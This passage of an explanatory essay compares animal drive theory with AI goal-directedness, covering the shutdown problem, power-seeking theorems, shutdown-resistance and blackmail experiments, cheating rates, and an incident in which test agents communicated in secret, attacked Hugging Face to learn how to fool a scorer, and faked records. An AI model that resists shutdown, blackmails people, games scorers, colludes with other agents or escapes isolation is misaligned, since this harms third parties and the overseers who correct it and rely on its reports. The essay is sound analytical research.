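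This shows that the pattern affects what the model does, much as stimulating AgRP neurons showed that those cells affect how much a mouse eats. The pattern seems to change how far the model will go to finish whatever task it has. But it does not represent any outcome, so it is not a goal in the way a satnav's destination is.

### What a goal is about

Even if researchers find a state that steers a system, they may not be able to identify the system's goal by looking only inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A probe of its brain would find "yellow", not "cheese". They conclude that a goal depends partly on the world outside the system, a view that philosophers call externalism.

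Suppose that two mice have exactly the same brain state, but one grew up where cheese was the only yellow thing and the other where bananas were. We might say that the first mouse is after cheese and the second is after bananas, though no probe could find a difference between them. Whether these descriptions are right hardly matters for predicting what the mice will do next. Both will run to a yellow sponge, and if we describe them as looking for something yellow, we can predict that neither will ignore the sponge in favour of a white cheese.

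The externalist is right, however, that what a state is about depends partly on how the network is connected to the world, and this affects real experiments. The state that Bush and colleagues read as "push this box to the left" is about a box only because the network's input comes from a Sokoban board. If someone connected the network to another game that used the same format, the same state would be about something else. Researchers therefore can't establish what a state is about through interventions alone, though interventions can establish what it does.

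### Whether the training objective settles the matter

Developers know what they rewarded a system for, but this may not reveal its goal. If an experimenter rewarded the yellow-seeking mouse only for finding cheese, and all the cheese was yellow, then looking for yellow things earned the mouse exactly as much as looking for cheese. Nothing in the training favoured one goal over the other, even though the experimenter would naturally say that she had trained the mouse to want cheese.

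An externalist could coherently define a system's goal as whatever it was trained for, just as a heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to. Under this definition, the mouse's goal would still be cheese if it ran past a white cheese to reach a yellow sponge. "Its goal is cheese" would then describe how the mouse was trained, and would not by itself rule out anything the mouse might do next.

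Xu and Rivera saw a similar problem with their own classifiers. They had no independent way to check which systems were goal-directed, and they could not assume that a certain kind of training makes a system goal-directed, because that was the hypothesis they wanted to test.

The same difficulty arises in experiments that plant an objective in a model and use it as the answer key. The researchers know how they trained the model and can measure what it does, but this may not establish that it has a goal. A model that brings up Italian dishes whenever someone mentions food may be trying to get people to eat them, or it may just have a habit of naming them. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by telling the model that the user will refuse any dish it suggests. If its goal is for the user to eat Italian food, and it understands the situation, it should start suggesting other food,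 such as sushi. Researchers could then look for an internal state that represents the user eating Italian food, and check whether suppressing that state stops the model from making this adjustment.

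## Whether AI systems have drives such as self-preservation

Some writers on AI think we can predict part of what an advanced system will do without knowing its goal. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, keep their goals unchanged and protect themselves. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he likened them to the drives of people and animals.

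Omohundro's AI drives only loosely resemble Hull's drive. Hull meant a state that grows when an animal goes without food, and he could test his claims about it on rats. Omohundro worked out what a rational system would do to achieve its goals, at a time when nobody had a system advanced enough to test his conclusions.

The words "unless explicitly counteracted" also affect the claim's empirical content. If a system lets people switch it off, a defender can say that its developers must have counteracted the drive. This reply is fair if we can check independently what the developers did, for instance from training records. Otherwise no behaviour could count against the claim.

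### From a goal to self-preservation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. Written out, the argument is:

1. The robot does whatever it expects will best achieve its goals.
2. It is more likely to bring the coffee if it stays on.
3. It knows that it can affect whether people switch it off.
4. None of its other goals gives it a stronger reason to let them.
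5. So it will try to stop people switching it off.

A robot is more likely to get coffee, win at chess or cure a disease if it stays on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals.

In this argument, the robot stays on only as a means to something else. If it has already delivered the coffee, or another robot is certain to deliver it, premise 2 fails and the robot has no reason to resist being switched off. A robot that valued survival for its own sake would still resist.

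The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more precise result in 2024, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out and criticises. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. In the simplest case, let U be the value the agent expects if it stays on and P the value it expects after shutdown. Let g be the chance of shutdown if it leaves the button alone, and f the lower chance if it interferes. By interfering, the agent gains

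[(1 − f)U + fP] − [(1 − g)U + gP] = (g − f)(U − P)

An agent that can make its own shutdown less likely gains by doing so whenever it expects more utility from staying on than from being shut down. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 from staying on and 0 from shutdown, and can lower the chance of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1. Interfering then raises its expected utility by 0.4 × 10 = 4. But an agent that expects more utility from shutdown will press the shutdown button itself. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer discusses giving an AI this preference by making shutdown its main goal.

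Thornley also assumes that the agent has no intrinsic preference about tampering with the button. An agent with a strong enough aversion to tampering would leave the button alone even when U is greater than P.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that most goals favour self-preservation, but they did not explain how to count goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a way to count them in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent gets a reward in each of a finite number of states and always follows the best policy for its reward function.

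Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in room A, B or C, and its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it reaches. We can assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes in 24 different orders. Each outcome has the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot does best to shut down in 6 orders and to stay on in the other 18. With 99 rooms instead of three, it does best to stay on in 99% of the orders.

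The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues measure power, roughly, by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions, and they show that the best move does not always lead to more power in this sense. In one small example, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is less likely to be the best one. A move that leads to more power is more likely to be the best one only under certain conditions, which the theorems specify.

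However, the theorems count reward functions and do not establish which one a real system has. Developers who want the robot to shut down can choose one of the six orders that favour shutdown. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the results to many agents that choose imperfectly, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. He concluded that trained systems will tend to seek power for most reward functions "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. The mouse that looked for yellow things instead of cheese would not meet this condition.

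In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the theorems with training. Many reward functions give the same rewards in the situations a system meets in training but different rewards in new ones. Krakovna and Kramár assumed that the system is equally likely to learn any of these functions. They described a new situation in which the system has one way to shut down and many ways to continue. Most of the functions favour continuing in that situation, by the same kind of exchange.

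Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. That person will walk away, although the situation is new. Extra options, such as using the snake to scare children, hardly make walking away less likely. Language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, if imperfectly. Thorstad accepts that models may get too little practice with shutdown requests in training, but the theorem does not imply this, and people can check it for a particular model.

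### What else a system may want

Thorstad objects mainly to premise 4. He argues that self-preservation may serve one of a system's goals without serving its goals taken together, because the system may also want to respect people's wishes. He disputes the claim that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down, and points out that a catastrophe would itself frustrate a great many goals.

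A request to shut down also gives the system information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot expects 10 from carrying on and 0 from shutdown. When someone urgently asks it to stop, it concludes that there is a 20% chance that carrying on would do damage worth −100. Carrying on is now worth

(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −100) = −12

so by Thornley's own theorem the robot should help people to switch it off. This works only if the robot cares about the damage and takes the request as a sign of it. A defender of the original argument can deny either point, but then has to give reasons for the denial.

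The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would tend to keep its desires unchanged, leave less to chance and keep its options open, but found no general tendency towards self-preservation. Whether the agent would tend to preserve itself depends on how we count outcomes. In the example with the rooms, shutdown was a single outcome, but the world could go on in different ways after a robot shuts down. If the robot could choose among three such futures, perhaps by leaving instructions for someone else, half of the possible preference orders would favour shutdown.

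Training can also remove the tendency. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they kept running. Thorstad gives the example of an agent on a small grid that has two steps before shutdown, or five if it goes to a button that delays it. Agents trained in the usual way often learn to go to the button, because the extra steps let them collect two coins. Agents trained by Cullen's method go to it only about half the time, and collect as many coins as they can in whatever time they have. They therefore collect fewer coins overall, which Thorstad considers a large loss to accept for a problem that may be smaller than people think.

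### Models that interfered with shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish simple tasks. The final version of this work, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. While solving maths problems, each model received a notice that going on to the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

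The experimenters had told these models to finish the problems but had not told them to accept shutdown. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they said the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When they added that it took priority over all other instructions, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time.

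Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that models resisted shutdown because they misunderstood which instruction came first. The team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted, and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the team stated that shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. Thorstad describes two further variations, tested on three leading models, that also eliminated the resistance. In one, the team explained exactly how to comply. In the other, they told the model that it was being shut down so that they could wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

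The second variation is the best evidence against a drive for self-preservation. A system trying to survive should have resisted more when it learned that it was about to be wiped, whereas one that was unsure what its instructions required should have resisted less when it received a reason.

Palisade could reply that it also tried clearer wording. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly explicit instructions, which reduced the resistance in OpenAI's models but did not always end it. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguity does not explain this difference, because the wording was the same in both places.

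In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader suggested that models recognise that staying on is useful for many goals but give this less weight than an explicit instruction. A reply distinguished a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the present task from a general tendency to keep running whatever the task, and saw little evidence of the general one. The reader's suggestion fits both resistance and compliance, so it has little content until someone says when the tendency should appear. Experimenters could apply outcome devaluation to a task instead of a food, by telling a model that another copy will finish the maths problems or that nobody needs the answers any more. A model that resists only to get the problems solved should then stop resisting, while one that has a general tendency to keep running should continue.

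Another well-known result has a similar range of explanations. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 fictional emails which implied that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example of the reasoning that typically preceded such threats. The model had instructions to serve American interests, and it wrote that shutdown would end its ability to do so. This reasoning fits Russell's robot better than it fits a wish to survive.

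Kutasov and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the model treats the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name does not affect what the model would lose by being shut down, so neither a survival drive nor Russell's argument predicts this difference. The researchers also found that training models on stories about AIs that behave well made blackmail less common, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

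### Lessons from research on apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this kind of research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In the best-known setback, the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied video recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and concluded that many of Nim's apparent sentences were responses to his teachers' own signs. Summerfield and colleagues think both fields have attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

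The comparison fits the blackmail result, which became famous as a story about one model in one scenario. It fits the shutdown experiments less well, because Schlatter and colleagues ran many trials and varied the instructions. But those experiments did lack a strong theory. The researchers had not settled beforehand which result would show that resistance was not self-preservation, so they could agree on how often a model resisted and still disagree about whether it was preserving itself.

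Some of Summerfield's colleagues have tried to do better. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied twelve features of the situations in which they tested 23 models. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal of its own, and six were not. If the strategic features make little difference to how often a model breaks the rules, a hidden goal is a poor explanation of why it breaks them. The researchers also took explicit steps to avoid circular analysis, the fault Skinner found in explaining behavior by hunger.

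### Whether tests of one trait agree

Miller trusted "thirst" as an explanation because treatments that matched on one measure should match on the others. Kutasov and colleagues carried out something close to this test for misbehaviour in AI. On average over three scenarios, including the one about blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. They tried several kinds of training:

| Training | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
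|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | about the same, with far less training text |

They then used a broader set of automated audits that differed from the three scenarios. Training on situations similar to those scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice did best of those they compared. The two kinds of training had matched on the scenarios but differed on the audits, so no single level of "misalignment" fits both results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

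Measures can agree after one kind of training and disagree after another. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The models that scored higher on recall of these documents also gave better answers to open questions about their values and did better on the blackmail test. From these models alone, a psychologist might have concluded that all three tests measured one trait. But the blackmail test became a poor measure of general misbehaviour once a model had trained on similar cases, just as grams eaten became a poor measure of hunger in Miller's brain-damaged rats.

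This makes it hard to interpret a single score, such as the cheating rates in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports how often AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent told to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

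In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that many people will draw the inference in the title from figures like Gray Swan's. That inference is sound only if the cheating Gray Swan measured and cheating with more at stake have a common cause.

A model's average rate of cheating is not enough to establish that it has a general disposition to cheat. Across 25 scenarios, a model that cheats 20% of the time in each has the same average as one that always cheats in five and never in the rest. The first model's rate may reflect a general disposition, but the second model may have five separate faults, which would tell us little about how it would behave in a new scenario.

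Before treating the cheating rate as a measure of one disposition, we would want to see that models that cheat more in some scenarios also cheat more in others, including new kinds of scenario. We would also want to rule out other explanations for the differences between models, such as some being better at spotting shortcuts or worse at understanding the rules. As with rats, comparing different models is not enough. A change that makes one model cheat less in some scenarios should also make it cheat less in others that its developers did not train it on.

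Some evidence supports a common cause. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without warnings against cheating. The warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. We would expect this shift if the models were trying to pass by whatever route was left. However, four of the models cheated more after a warning.

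How often agents cheat also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Even when the record labelled the cheat as rejected, most agents copied it.

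Vaid's agents may still have had a disposition to cheat. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, and a disposition to cheat can likewise produce different cheating rates in agents that work alone and agents that watch others cheat. Even on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Copying cannot explain this difference, because the new record was empty. Something from the earlier problem must have carried over, perhaps an assumption about what the tests would accept.

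The reported rate of cheating also depends on how researchers look for it. Kouremetis compares three audits of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records. Another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% when models had no warning. The audits covered different models and conditions, so their results do not strictly contradict one another. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model's behaviour. UK AISI, the security institute where Summerfield works, likewise treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

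### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the tasks. The evaluation organisation METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents, and OpenAI then let METR examine this one.

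METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents that joined the attack were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The best evidence for this is that the agents already had the answers. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that it had exploited a particular weakness. Within hours of setting up their message board, and days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, and an impossible task would have no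 legitimate solution to steal.

The agents carried on because they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Their behavior fits this false assumption better than it fits the facts, which is some evidence that they were acting on a belief, as Heyes and Dickinson's criteria require. Before the attack, they had spent more than a day on other projects to deceive the scorer or alter their records.

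Which motive we attribute to the agents affects what OpenAI should do next. Better protection for the answers might have prevented the attack if the agents wanted the answers, but it would not have if they wanted to learn about the scorer.

METR's case has weaknesses. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The agents under investigation had faked entries in about 7% of the records, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. These agents' written reasoning may also misstate why they acted, just as Davidson's poisoner might sincerely give the wrong reason. The fact that they already had the flags is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on whether their stated reasons are accurate.

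Most importantly, METR could not run the main model. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates the motives behind several models' misbehaviour, recommends forming hypotheses by reading a model's reasoning, then testing them by changing the situation. It found the second step by far the most effective. With access to the model, METR could have told new agents that the scorer checked only the flag. If METR's account is correct, those agents should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone.

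METR also attributes the attack partly to a general inclination among the agents to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in, but an agent that tends to continue whatever the others are doing would look helpful without caring about them. Nearly as large a share of Vaid's agents copied a cheat just because a teammate's had succeeded. Better evidence for helpfulness is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task and could benefit only the agents still running afterwards.

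Those experiments also count against a basic drive for self-preservation. One agent had much of its budget left when others urged it to end its run early, because the way the run ended might reveal something about the scorer. It hesitated to give up its chance of success, then decided that this chance was already close to zero and agreed. Another agent removed a similar experiment from its run after estimating that the experiment was more likely to spoil the task than to help. Both agents considered what they might lose in their chance of passing, and in the reasoning that METR quotes, neither valued continuing to run for its own sake.
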